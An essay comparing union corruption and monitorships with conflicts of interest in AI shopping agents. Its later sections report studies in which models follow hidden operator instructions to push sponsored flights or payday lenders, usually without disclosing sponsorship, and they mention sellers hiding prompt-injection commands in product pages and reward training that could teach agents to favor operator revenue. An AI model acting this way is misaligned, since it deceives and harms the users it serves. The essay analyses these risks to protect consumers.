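In March 2021, FCA, Fiat Chrysler's American company and now part of the carmaker Stellantis, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Taft-Hartley Act (IRS, *FCA US LLC sentenced in connection with conspiracy to make illegal payments*, 2021). Its executives had given more than $3.5 million to senior officials of the United Auto Workers (UAW) between 2009 and 2016, according to the Justice Department's *FCA US LLC Charged for Making Illegal Payments to UAW Officials*. They paid off a $262,000 mortgage for General Holiefield, a UAW vice president, and paid for golf, parties, designer shoes and an Italian-made shotgun.

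The money went through a training center that the company and the union ran together. Section 302 allows employers to fund such joint bodies, so the payments could pass as legitimate.

Alphons Iacobelli, FCA's lead labor negotiator, admitted making the payments to win concessions for the company in negotiating and applying its union contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Fiat Chrysler's Former Vice President for Employee Relations Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. Small concessions would have been enough to cover the payments. If the contracts covered 40,000 workers who each worked 2,000 hours a year, they applied to 640 million hours of work over eight years, and the company would recover the $3.5 million by cutting labor costs by a little over half a cent an hour. Including FCA's $30 million fine raises the break-even point to about 5 cents an hour.

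No court has decided whether the payments made the contracts worse. General Motors sued FCA in 2019, alleging that the bribes had bought FCA cheaper labor than its rivals could get, but the courts dismissed the case because GM's losses were too indirect. UAW members vote on their contracts. In 2015 about 65 percent of FCA's union workers rejected the first contract negotiated that year under Norwood Jewell, a UAW vice president who later went to prison for taking the company's money. They then approved a second contract with better terms. Members can vote down a bad deal without knowing why their negotiator accepted it, but they can't learn from the vote what an honest negotiator would have obtained.

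By January 2021 the investigation had produced 15 convictions, including those of three FCA executives. Iacobelli received 66 months in prison. Two former UAW presidents, Gary Jones and Dennis Williams, also pleaded guilty, but their crime was spending the union's own money on villas, golf and cigars, which Section 302 does not cover.

### Contracts with unions the workers had never met

In Mexico, employers often chose the union. They signed a "protection contract" with a friendly union leader, sometimes before a factory had hired anyone, and many workers learned of the union only when they tried to start their own. The leader collected dues or payments, the workers got little beyond the legal minimum, and the contract made it hard for a genuine union to represent them.

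American law forbids employers to dominate or finance a union. It also forbids them to recognize one that lacks majority support, and the Supreme Court held in *Bernhard-Altmann* (1961) that an honest mistake about that support is no defense.

Mexico reformed its labor law in 2019, partly to meet commitments under a new trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Unions had until May 1, 2023, to put their existing contracts to a secret vote of the workers covered. Mexico's Federal Center for Conciliation and Labor Registration counted about 30,500 contracts that survived, or 22 percent of the roughly 139,000 registered. That count includes votes that unions had requested by the deadline and held by the end of July.

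Some of the other 108,500 or so contracts belonged to businesses that had closed, so not all of them were shams. Most lapsed because no union put them to a vote, and workers voted down only a small share. A union that doesn't ask its members to approve a contract has probably done little for them, but the count doesn't distinguish protection contracts from defunct ones.

A yes vote is also weak evidence that a union is genuine if the union runs the vote. At General Motors' plant in Silao, officials halted the first vote in April 2021 after finding destroyed ballots. The United States then used a procedure in the trade agreement under which a factory that denies workers' rights can lose its tariff benefits. When workers voted again under closer supervision that August, they rejected the contract by 3,214 votes to 2,623. An independent union won the right to represent them in February 2022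 and negotiated an 8.5 percent raise.

A union that wants a first contract must now show that at least 30 percent of the workers support it, and a majority must approve the contract. The United States has used the trade procedure against dozens of other workplaces. Workers whose old contracts lapsed kept their existing benefits, but many now have no union bargaining for them. Unions from the old confederations still hold many of the surviving contracts.

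### Why officials outlast their members' attention

A union can gradually stop serving its members even if no employer has paid it. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this happens in every large democratic organization. He mainly studied German socialists and their unions, whose principles should have made them resistant to rule by a few.

Michels argued that a union's size leads to control by its officials, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Thousands of workers can't negotiate a contract together, so they appoint officials to do it. The officials learn the law and the employer's finances, run the union's newspaper, control its money and decide what comes before a meeting. Ordinary members have jobs and families, and most are content to leave the work to someone else. Officials who used to work at machines would lose their new salary and status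 if they lost their posts. They therefore grow cautious about anything that might endanger the organization, and use their advantages to stay in office.

Long rule by the same people makes capture harder to correct, though entrenched leaders are not necessarily captured and may still bargain well. Long rule also helps explain how payments like FCA's could continue for years, since officials who owe their careers to the leadership have little to gain by exposing it.

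*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, examined an exception, the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. The union had two permanent parties that competed for its top offices, and incumbents regularly lost. The opposition had its own leaders and ways of reaching members, so printers heard criticism of the officials from people who could replace them.

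Lipset and colleagues traced this to unusual conditions. Printers often worked at night and socialized together, forming clubs and friendships that the officials did not control. Strong local unions had existed before the national one and kept much of their independence. Printers also earned good wages, so an official who lost an election could return to the trade without losing much income or standing. The study disproves the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, but one union with such favorable conditions is little evidence of how often other unions could avoid it.

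Congress tried to create some of these conditions with the Landrum-Griffin Act of 1959, which it passed after Senate hearings exposed corruption in several unions. The Act gives members the right to speak freely, run for office and sue their union. It also makes officers legally responsible for using the union's money for its members, and it requires unions to file public financial reports every year.

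National unions must hold elections at least every five years, but they may let convention delegates choose the leaders. After an election, only the Secretary of Labor can challenge it in court, and a judge orders a new one only if a violation may have affected the result. A single caucus controlled the UAW for more than 70 years, as Workplace Fairness noted in *Opening the Door to a More Democratic UAW*, and the Act was in force for most of that time.

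### A monitor for the auto workers

The government sued the UAW in December 2020 and settled the case through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. Under the *Consent Decree* (2021) of the U.S. District Court, Eastern District of Michigan, the union proposed three candidates for monitor, the Justice Department chose the lawyer Neil Barofsky, and the judge appointed him. The monitor can investigate officials, bring disciplinary charges and supervise elections, but the union still negotiates its own contracts.

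The union pays for all of this. *Cost of fed oversight of UAW skyrockets as union moves from scandal* (Snell, Noble and Ramseth) reported that the bill had passed $25.3 million. That is about $63 for each of the union's 400,000 active members. Because the money comes out of everyone's dues, the arrangement avoids the free-rider problem that Olson described. But a monitor who earns more when there is more to investigate has a reason to keep finding work, so it matters that a judge can end the arrangement.

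The decree left the choice of voting system to the members. The executive board had long objected that direct elections would let outsiders influence the union, according to *UAW Reforms May Face Top-Level Resistance* (Szczesny, 2020). In 2021 members chose direct elections by 89,615 votes to 50,971, or 63.7 percent (IRS, *District Judge enters order approving historic change to the UAW constitution*, 2022). Shawn Fain, an opposition candidate, then beat the sitting president by fewer than 500 votes in a runoff. In 2023 Fain led a strike against the three big Detroit carmakers that won record contracts and restored yearly cost-of-living raises (Meyerson, *The Militants’ Victory at the UAW*, 2026).

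The *Monitor's Tenth Status Report* (2024) credits the union with real reforms, including its first compliance department and a working internal audit. It also describes a staff survey in which about 100 people said they had seen misconduct in the previous year, and more than 30 percent of them had not reported it. Over 40 percent of respondents said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting misconduct.

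In April 2026 the monitor found that Fain and his office had deliberately made false accusations against Margaret Mock, the union's secretary-treasurer, over the union's investment fund (Bloomberg Government, *UAW Head Falsely Accused Official of Wrongdoing, Filing Says*, 2026).

In a June report, the monitor found that Fain had improperly sought a bonus for employees at Stellantis's training center, which would have benefited his fiancée, who worked there. The World Socialist Web Site, which supported a rival candidate, quotes the findings at length in *UAW Monitor’s report details “pattern of retaliation” by Shawn Fain* (2026). Fain had also removed Rich Boyer, the vice president who declined to approve the bonus, from the job of dealing with Stellantis. The monitor rejected all seven of Fain's stated reasons, according to *The UAW Monitor’s Latest Report Confirmed Everything Rich Boyer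 Has Been Saying* (2026) by LRI Online, a consultancy that works for employers. The monitor concluded that one of the real reasons was that Boyer had settled about 200 grievances that Fain wanted to keep open as leverage against the company.

If these findings are right, a leader who bargained hard against the carmakers also misused the office to benefit family, which no one would have discovered from the bargaining results alone.

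Fain's supporters think the monitor has abused his position. In *The War on the UAW*, Fanger (2026) linked the investigations to the monitor's dislike of the union's call for a ceasefire in Gaza, and in *Monitor Amok!*, Meyerson (2026) accused him of taking sides in the union's election. Publishing findings against a candidate two months before ballots go out can affect the vote. But the findings could be true whatever the monitor's motives, and some rest on Fain's own statements. For example, Fain admitted that Stellantis had confirmed in writing an agreement that Boyer had supposedly failed to secure.

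Members re-elected Fain in October 2026 with 68 percent of the vote, according to unofficial results in *UAW's Fain claims re-election with two-thirds of the vote* (Gruenberg 2026). Those interviewed for In These Times' *A Sweeping Reelection Victory for Shawn Fain and His Slate at UAW* mostly cited better contracts. Only about 10 percent of active and retired members returned a ballot, so a small minority still chose the leaders, though turnout was higher than the Co-operative Group's 3 percent. Fain's slate was also on course to hold every seat but one on the executive board. The losing candidates had formed their own slate for the election, but the UAW does not yet have a permanent opposition like the one the printers had.

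The monitor's six-year term would run until about May 2027, but the court's authority over the decree ends on January 12, 2027 unless the union or the government asks for more time by then and shows good grounds. In November 2025 the monitor warned that a failure to reform could prolong the oversight (CBT News, *UAW monitor warns of toxic culture amid leadership challenges*). The findings against Fain give the government grounds to ask for an extension, as do the reports of a federal grand jury investigation mentioned by Billet (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an employers' lobby. But the Justice Department agreed in 2026 to release the Teamsters from oversight.

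### Thirty-seven years of supervision

The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and many other workers, accepted federal oversight in 1989 to settle a racketeering case over organized crime's influence in the union. The settlement also introduced direct elections, but these did not always prevent misconduct. Officials overturned the 1996 election after finding that Ron Carey's winning campaign had benefited from union money, and they barred him from running again. Members might never have learned of this without an outside investigator.

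Judge Loretta Preska approved the end of federal oversight of the Teamsters in September 2026. She cited the independent review officer's view that the union can now detect and deal with major corruption itself, according to the union's report, Deniz (2026), *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union*. The oversight was costing members $4.5 million a year, or about $3.50 each, and had produced only three minor cases in two years, according to Gruenberg (2026), *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends*. So few cases could mean that the union is clean or that the investigators were finding less. One veteran reformer quoted by Gruenberg welcomed the ruling but attributed its timing to the union president's friendship with Donald Trump.

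The Teamsters still hold direct elections, which experts told Law360 had been a key factor in keeping organized crime out (*Election Reforms Key As Teamsters Monitorship Winds Down*). But a candidate for president must first win 5 percent of the votes at the union's convention. In 2026 only the incumbent, Sean O'Brien, reached that threshold, so he won a second term without a vote by the 1.3 million members. An employer or a criminal group would find it harder to control a mass vote than a convention, but members lose that protection when convention delegates can prevent a contest.

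### What one worker can demand

A majority vote does little to protect workers whom the majority wants to harm. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), an all-white union was the exclusive representative of the railroad's firemen, who tended the locomotives' boilers. The union negotiated limits on the jobs that Black firemen could hold. Bester Steele, a Black fireman, lost a good post to white men with less seniority and could not join the union to vote against the agreement. The Supreme Court ruled that a union with exclusive power must represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly and without hostile discrimination, but it did not order the union to admit Black members.

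Because workers cannot individually opt out of union representation, the law imposes this duty of fair representation on the union. *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967) set its limits. Benjamin Owens, a meatpacking worker with high blood pressure, wanted his job back after sick leave. The union pursued his grievance and paid for another medical examination, but declined to go to arbitration when the result was unfavorable. A jury sided with Owens, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict, holding that a union breaches its duty only if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. The Court also held that workers have no absolute right to arbitration, even when they have a good case.

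The standard for contract negotiations is just as lenient. In *Air Line Pilots v. O'Neill* (1991), pilots complained that their union had settled a strike at Continental Airlines on worse terms than they would have had if it had given up. The Court held that a settlement is arbitrary only if it is so unreasonable as to be irrational, and a bad deal doesn't meet that test.

The standard is lenient for good reasons. A union must choose between members with conflicting interests, as it did in the Ford seniority case, and it would have trouble settling anything if each worker could take every dispute to arbitration. But the standard is of little use against capture. Taking a bribe is bad faith, but a worker who sees only a mediocre contract has no evidence of a bribe. Federal investigators uncovered the FCA payments by tracing the money.

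### How much corruption, and how much gain

Proven corruption affects a small share of unions. Roughly 20,000 unions file financial reports, and the Labor Department's Office of Labor-Management Standards has secured several dozen convictions in a typical recent year. Most of these cases involve theft from a union, often by a local treasurer, and few involve payments from an employer. The true number of cases must be higher, because some schemes go undetected and others run for years before anyone discovers them.

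Still, unions usually raise their members' pay. Among full-time workers in 2024, the median union member earned $1,337 a week and the median nonunion worker $1,138, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of that gap reflects differences in jobs and workers. After adjusting for these, Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and Naidu (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, estimate a union pay advantage of roughly 10 to 20 percent across most of the period they studied.

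In *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, DiNardo and Lee (2004) found a less favorable result, with unionization having little effect on wages. They compared workplaces where a union barely won its election with those where it barely lost, which makes the two groups much more alike. A union that barely wins may have less bargaining power than one with broad support, so this result and the earlier one could both be right. Dues commonly take 1 to 2 percent of pay. A 10 percent raise covers that several times over, but a worker whose union wins no raise is worse off by the full amount of the dues.

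## How an AI agent acting for many users can be turned towards sellers or its operator

Anyone who dislikes one AI shopping assistant can open another within a minute, whereas a worker can't hire a different union, but the new assistant may not be able to shop in the same places. Amazon stops outside agents from buying in its store, and in November 2026 United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). Users also have to notice that their assistant is choosing badly, and experiments suggest that many wouldn't.

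### What the agents do and how their operators earn money

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, lets the company's AI agents pay for what they find. A user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute number, so the agent and the shop never see the real one. Only American subscribers to the Pro plan can use Wallet so far. OpenAI expects that people will eventually leave purchases entirely to the agent, within limits on spending, category or time.

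About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Nearly 100 million, or about one in twelve, were paying for it by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI has to cover the cost of the rest another way. It takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but it sells advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that ads in ChatGPT were earning about $100 million a year within six weeks of their first trial in January 2026. Shopify merchants can now advertise there too (Nichols, *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*, 2026), as can clients of Amazon's advertising business (MediaPost, *Amazon Lets Advertisers Use ChatGPT Via OpenAI Partnership*, 2026).

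An operator can show ads without changing what the agent recommends. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the answer, separate from the generated text. A commission would be a stronger temptation to change the recommendation, because the operator's income would then depend on what the user buys.

Amazon has more ways to earn. Its agent, Alexa for Shopping, had over 400 million users in a year, as Constantin reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). It can fill a cart, buy household essentials, compare products and track prices, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026). Amazon sells its own goods, charges other merchants a commission and sells them advertising. Suppose a user asks for a phone charger, and four of equal quality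 are on sale:

| Charger | User pays | Amazon earns |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own brand, which costs it $9 | $15 | $6.00 |
| Merchant on Amazon that pays a 15% commission and $1.50 for an ad | $16 | $3.90 |
| Merchant on Amazon that pays a 15% commission only | $13 | $1.95 |
| Another website | $12 | $0 |

In this example, Amazon tends to earn less when the user pays less. Amazon also wants shoppers to come back, and a user who finds the $12 charger may stop trusting the agent, but a user who never looks elsewhere won't find it. Rijo noted in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (2026) that Amazon has begun taking orders by text message and has not said whether the replies will contain ads.

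Subscriptions avoid this conflict but create a smaller one. The operator pays for the computing time each extra search uses but collects the same monthly fee, so it has a reason to let the agent stop searching early.

### One shopper at a time

Wallet and Alexa for Shopping buy for one person at a time. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon describes a service that collects orders from thousands of users and asks sellers to bid for them, as a GPO does. Such pooling still seems rare among consumer agents.

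Users therefore miss group discounts, but the operator still controls access to a large group of buyers. Suppose a million users a year ask for headphones, and two brands suit them equally well. Each brand makes a $20 profit on a pair. Pooling the requests and committing to one brand could cut the price by almost $20, just as pooling lowered the glove price for the ten hospitals. An operator that serves users separately could instead sell the top recommendation to one brand and collect most of the $20 million, while each user would see an ordinary recommendation at the usual price.

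### Instructions that favor sponsors

The simplest way to steer an agent is to tell it what to recommend. An operator can do this in the system prompt, instructions that the underlying AI model reads before each conversation and that users normally can't see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested how 23 models respond when those instructions favor a sponsor. The researchers told each model that it was a flight-booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines. The model then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at just over half the price.

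Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1 percent of users who seemed well off and 48.6 percent of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to users who seemed poor, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so 27 percent of the time.

In a second experiment, the user had already asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it still brought up the sponsored flight about 94 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the price in only about a fifth of answers, but they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never presented the sponsored flight as better, but it also left out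 the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time.

An agent may not put customers first even when its operator tells it to. Most models responded to such an instruction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after receiving it, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. Two Qwen models released in February and April 2026 did so in 81 and 73 percent of trials, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model classified the answers. With two other classifiers, the average for the same answers rose to 65 and 71 percent.

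They also varied the booking site's commission. Raising it from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by at least 78. GPT-3.5 Turbo was thus much less sensitive to commission than the human adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, who leans further towards a product as its commission grows, presumably because nothing in GPT-3.5 Turbo's training tied its choices to the site's income. But the operator receives the commission and can rewrite the model's instructions when a sponsor offers more.

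Users can reduce sponsored recommendations with their own instructions. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations from the open-weight models fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent. Maier and colleagues emphasize the table, but asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4 percent. Most of the effect may therefore come from telling the agent to decide on price, which is less useful for products that differ in quality. The instructions also worked only because the cheap flight was in the list the model received, and a user's request could not have restored it if the operator had removed it.

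The most troubling result came from a test in which the user was in financial distress and the agent was told to promote payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted mentions of lenders by keyword, so the totals could include warnings against them, but a manual check suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2 percent.

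Researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions in both studies, so the results show how readily models comply but not how often real operators give such instructions. Neither study covers the newest models behind the leading assistants in late 2026.

### Paid items in the data an agent reads

An agent can pick up paid content from outside even when its operator is honest. Agents search, compare and book by calling tools that other companies run, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's model then reads the text or data these tools return. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues queried public MCP servers, which provide these tools, to see how many returned ads.

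Only 579 of the 101,363 servers that responded to outsiders, or 0.57 percent, showed evidence of advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues call this a lower bound, because another 159,724 servers required a login. The count also doesn't measure how many people's agents use each server.

Where ads did appear, agents got little warning. Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 percent of the links did not show where they led. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, but adding words such as "buy" and "online" changed many of them. Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could classify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's owner money when a user buys, though a tool might have returned many of those products anyway. Only 197 ads, on nine servers, were sponsored placements, which can change what the agent sees first.

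Labels change what agents choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shoppers in a mock online store. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The study shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored", in 500 versions for each of eight kinds of product. A "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to choose a product.

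This seems to contradict the flight experiments, but there the agent's own operator asked it to favor sponsors, while here the tag was one fact about a product on the store's page. A seller that pays for a placement therefore has a reason to leave the label off, at least when it expects an independent agent to read the page. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP give every paid item a standard label, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes.

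A store can also steer an agent through the order of its results. Allouah and colleagues estimated a score *U* for each product from its position, price, rating and other features. The probability that the agent chooses product *j* is

*P*ⱼ = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum covers all eight products on the page. If the products are identical, each should have a 12.5 percent chance. With the estimates for GPT-4.1, the product in the top left corner has a chance of about 37 percent and the one in the bottom right about 4 percent. A store that sells the top left position is then selling many of the agent's decisions.

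The best position for a product differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose more often from the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose more often from the right. Telling an agent to ignore position had little effect, and the bias remained when the store sent a plain list of data instead of a page. These are 2025 models, and later ones may behave differently. But a bias can also change direction without disappearing, as when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its choices from the bottom row to the top.

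### Sellers who write for the agent

Sellers can influence an agent without paying anyone if they can learn which product descriptions make it more likely to buy. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve one product's description. One round of editing significantly raised that product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model doing the shopping.

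Some of this may be harmless, because a clearer description can help an agent find the right product, just as it helps a person. But the product itself did not change, so any extra sales came from how well the text suited the buyer's model. Millions of users may share that model, so once a seller finds phrases that work on it, the same phrases can influence purchases for all of them.

A dishonest seller can hide commands in a product page that tell the agent, for instance, to ignore cheaper offers. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

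### Shops that let the agent in

An agent can also come to favour certain shops because it can complete purchases there. OpenAI warned that websites may accidentally block Wallet purchases and that fraud filters may reject them. It has published a guide for businesses on how to avoid blocking its agents, send OpenAI product data and set up a profile in ChatGPT.

Suppose a lamp costs $40 at a small shop whose fraud filter rejects the agent's payment, and $44 at a shop that has followed OpenAI's guide. The user gets the $44 lamp even though nobody paid for a recommendation. The problem should shrink if most businesses adopt the guide, but it could grow if operators began charging for easy access.

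Amazon's block has a larger effect because it keeps out every rival agent on purpose. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient", and a store has good reason to worry about mistaken orders. But with the block in place, a shopper who wants an AI agent to buy on Amazon must use Amazon's. An independent agent can still send the user to another store, but it can't choose neutrally among Amazon's listings and buy the best one.

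### Agents that bargain with other agents

Besides choosing from a list, an agent can haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained with one another over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. The buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could. The experiment covered 50 products, with five budgets for each, and let the agents talk for up to 30 rounds.

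Stronger models got better deals, but the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the gap between the average discounts won by the best and worst buyers was only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points. On a $1,000 laptop, those gaps are worth $26 and $149. If current models still behave this way, sellers gain more than buyers from paying for the best agent.

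Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Those with generous budgets also settled sooner and got smaller discounts, despite their instructions. Together with the flight experiments, this suggests that users may pay more simply because they told the agent their budget.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over real people's belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the trading without checking back with the employees. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

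Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without telling the participants how they differed. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly 12 or 13 percent. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

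People hardly noticed, giving deals by both models almost the same fairness score (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly improve its prices, so users with the weaker model could not make up the difference with better instructions. The participants were colleagues who volunteered for a trial by their employer, and the stakes were small. People would probably examine a bad deal more closely if they were buying a car. But these users could compare all four sets of results side by side, which a shopper with one assistant cannot do.

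### Training that rewards revenue

Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes those that score well more likely. The agent's operator decides what earns a high score, and scoring by users' ratings won't protect users from worse deals they don't notice.

Suppose an operator trains its agent to maximize the user's rating, from 1 to 5, plus a tenth of the dollars the operator earns from the sale. The $13 charger and Amazon's $15 charger are equally good, but users give the first an average of 4.5 and the second 4.4 because a few of them mind the price. If Amazon used this formula, the cheaper charger would score about 4.7 and its own brand 5.0. Over many rounds of training, the agent would learn to recommend the more expensive one. Someone who read the system prompt would find nothing wrong, because there would be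 no written instruction to do this.

None of the experiments above trained a model this way, and they are not evidence that Amazon or OpenAI does. An operator could also create the bias by accident. For example, it might reward the agent for completed purchases because they seem to show that users are satisfied, and the agent might then learn to discourage people from waiting for a sale or buying nothing.

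### How AI agents differ from human ones

An operator can change millions of bargains at once, whereas a corrupt buyer at a cooperative can spoil only the contracts he or she handles. If the operator's agents make 200 million purchases a year and a new instruction adds 50 cents to each, users lose $100 million a year in total. But someone who makes ten of those purchases loses only $5, and so has even less reason to investigate than a hospital with a bad GPO contract. The operator can correct a mistake just as quickly, if someone finds it.

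The same company may also work for both sides. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* reports that OpenAI now offers Business Agents, which answer customers' questions for American online shops. A shopper's agent could soon ask a shop's agent for a discount while OpenAI runs both. The shopper's agent might have information that its user would pay $500, and the shop's agent that the shop would accept $400. OpenAI would have to keep each agent's information from the other, and neither the shopper nor the shop could easily check that it did.

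Users also can't see what the agent turned down. ChatGPT Wallet asks them to approve the items and the total, which guards against purchases they never wanted but doesn't show them that the agent passed over the same lamp for $4 less. A hospital can't see the bids its GPO rejects either, but it employs people who know roughly what gloves cost. Most shoppers buy a washing machine once in ten years, so they are less likely to know what one should cost.

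Members of a GPO normally pay the same contract price, but the operator of an AI agent can sell better bargaining to some of its users. Subscribers to AI assistants often get stronger models than free users do. Project Deal suggests what could happen if the same were true of negotiation. When participants traded with one another, part of the Opus users' gains came at the Haiku users' expense. An operator whose users buy and sell among themselves could charge some of them for an advantage over the others, and those who lost money might still be satisfied with the service.

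AI agents also have advantages over human ones. GPOs are worth joining partly because a single contract costs a hospital thousands of dollars in staff time, whereas Maier and colleagues put the cost of an AI price comparison at a fraction of a cent. An agent can ask 50 shops for a quote on one lamp, or haggle through 30 rounds over a discount too small for a person to bother with. People who can't afford a professional negotiator could use an agent for everyday purchases, and even a slightly biased agent might save them money compared with shopping alone. Sellers also can't bribe a model with golf trips or a paid-off mortgage, so they have to influence it through its operator or the data it reads.

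Records may be the greatest advantage AI agents have over human buyers. A human buyer's reasons for rejecting an offer often go unrecorded. An agent's operator can store every search result, offer and reply, and Wallet already records what the user approved. With a full log, an auditor could find the $40 lamp and see why the agent didn't buy it. But the operator holds the log, and the user who paid $44 has no copy.

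## Rules on pay, loyalty and exit for AI agents

American law lets a hospital purchasing group take money from suppliers but makes it a crime for a union official to take money from an employer. Congress has not adopted either rule for the companies that run AI shopping agents. These companies may take commissions from the sellers their agents choose between, and no federal statute specifically requires them to put the shopper first.

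### A ban on payments from sellers

A ban modeled on the union rule would forbid an operator to accept anything of value from a seller. Its effect would depend on its wording. In the phone charger example, a merchant making a $16 sale paid Amazon a $2.40 commission and $1.50 for an ad. If the law banned only commissions, the merchant could pay the full $3.90 for the ad. Drugmakers' payments shifted from rebates to fees in much the same way after employers claimed the rebates.

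An effective ban would therefore have to cover every payment from a seller, whatever it is called, including payments to the operator's affiliates and to companies whose search tools the agent uses. It would also have to cover payments for other services. Otherwise a seller could buy $1 million of advertising elsewhere on the operator's site, on the understanding that the agent would favor its products.

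Even then, Amazon would earn $6 on its own-brand charger without a payment from anyone. To remove that incentive, the law would have to stop a company from owning both a shop and a shopper's agent. A milder rule could require separate managers and accounts, but the two businesses would still share an owner, as Express Scripts and Ascent do.

### Caps, disclosure and share-back

A cap would still let sellers pay the agent's operator, up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percent of the price, and the seller of the $16 charger pays the full 80 cents while the seller of the $13 charger pays nothing. Eighty cents would not tempt a human buyer, but an agent can make the same choice 200 million times a year and earn its operator $160 million. A flat fee of, say, 50 cents an order from every seller would work better, because the operator would earn the same whichever charger the agent picked. But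 the operator would still earn nothing if the user bought from a website outside the scheme or kept the old charger.

Hospital purchasing groups disclose their fees once a year, after the goods have arrived. An AI operator could disclose its fees before each purchase, for example by showing that it earns $3.90 from one charger and $1.95 from another. The app should display this itself rather than leaving it to the agent, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested often left the sponsorship out. A user who lets the agent buy without asking will never see the disclosure. But disclosure may help watchdogs more than shoppers, because if operators published the figures in a standard format, consumer groups and rival agents could collect millions of them and look for patterns.

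With full share-back, the operator would pass all the money it gets from sellers to the user. The $16 charger would then cost $12.10 and the $13 one $11.05, making the second cheaper than the $12 charger from another website. The operator would have no reason to prefer any of them and would earn its income from subscriptions. A 90 percent share-back would leave it with 39 cents from the first charger and about 20 cents from the second, so it would still tend to favor the more expensive one. Ads that a seller buys by the month are hard to divide among individual purchases. An operator might also pay users in store credit, which would give them a reason to stay.

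### A fee based on savings

An operator could instead keep 10 percent of what it saves the user, provided that it does not choose the price used to measure savings. If savings were measured from list price, the operator would earn $2.40 on a $16 charger listed at $40, but only 20 cents on a $12 charger listed at $14. PBMs had the same reason to prefer drugs with high list prices.

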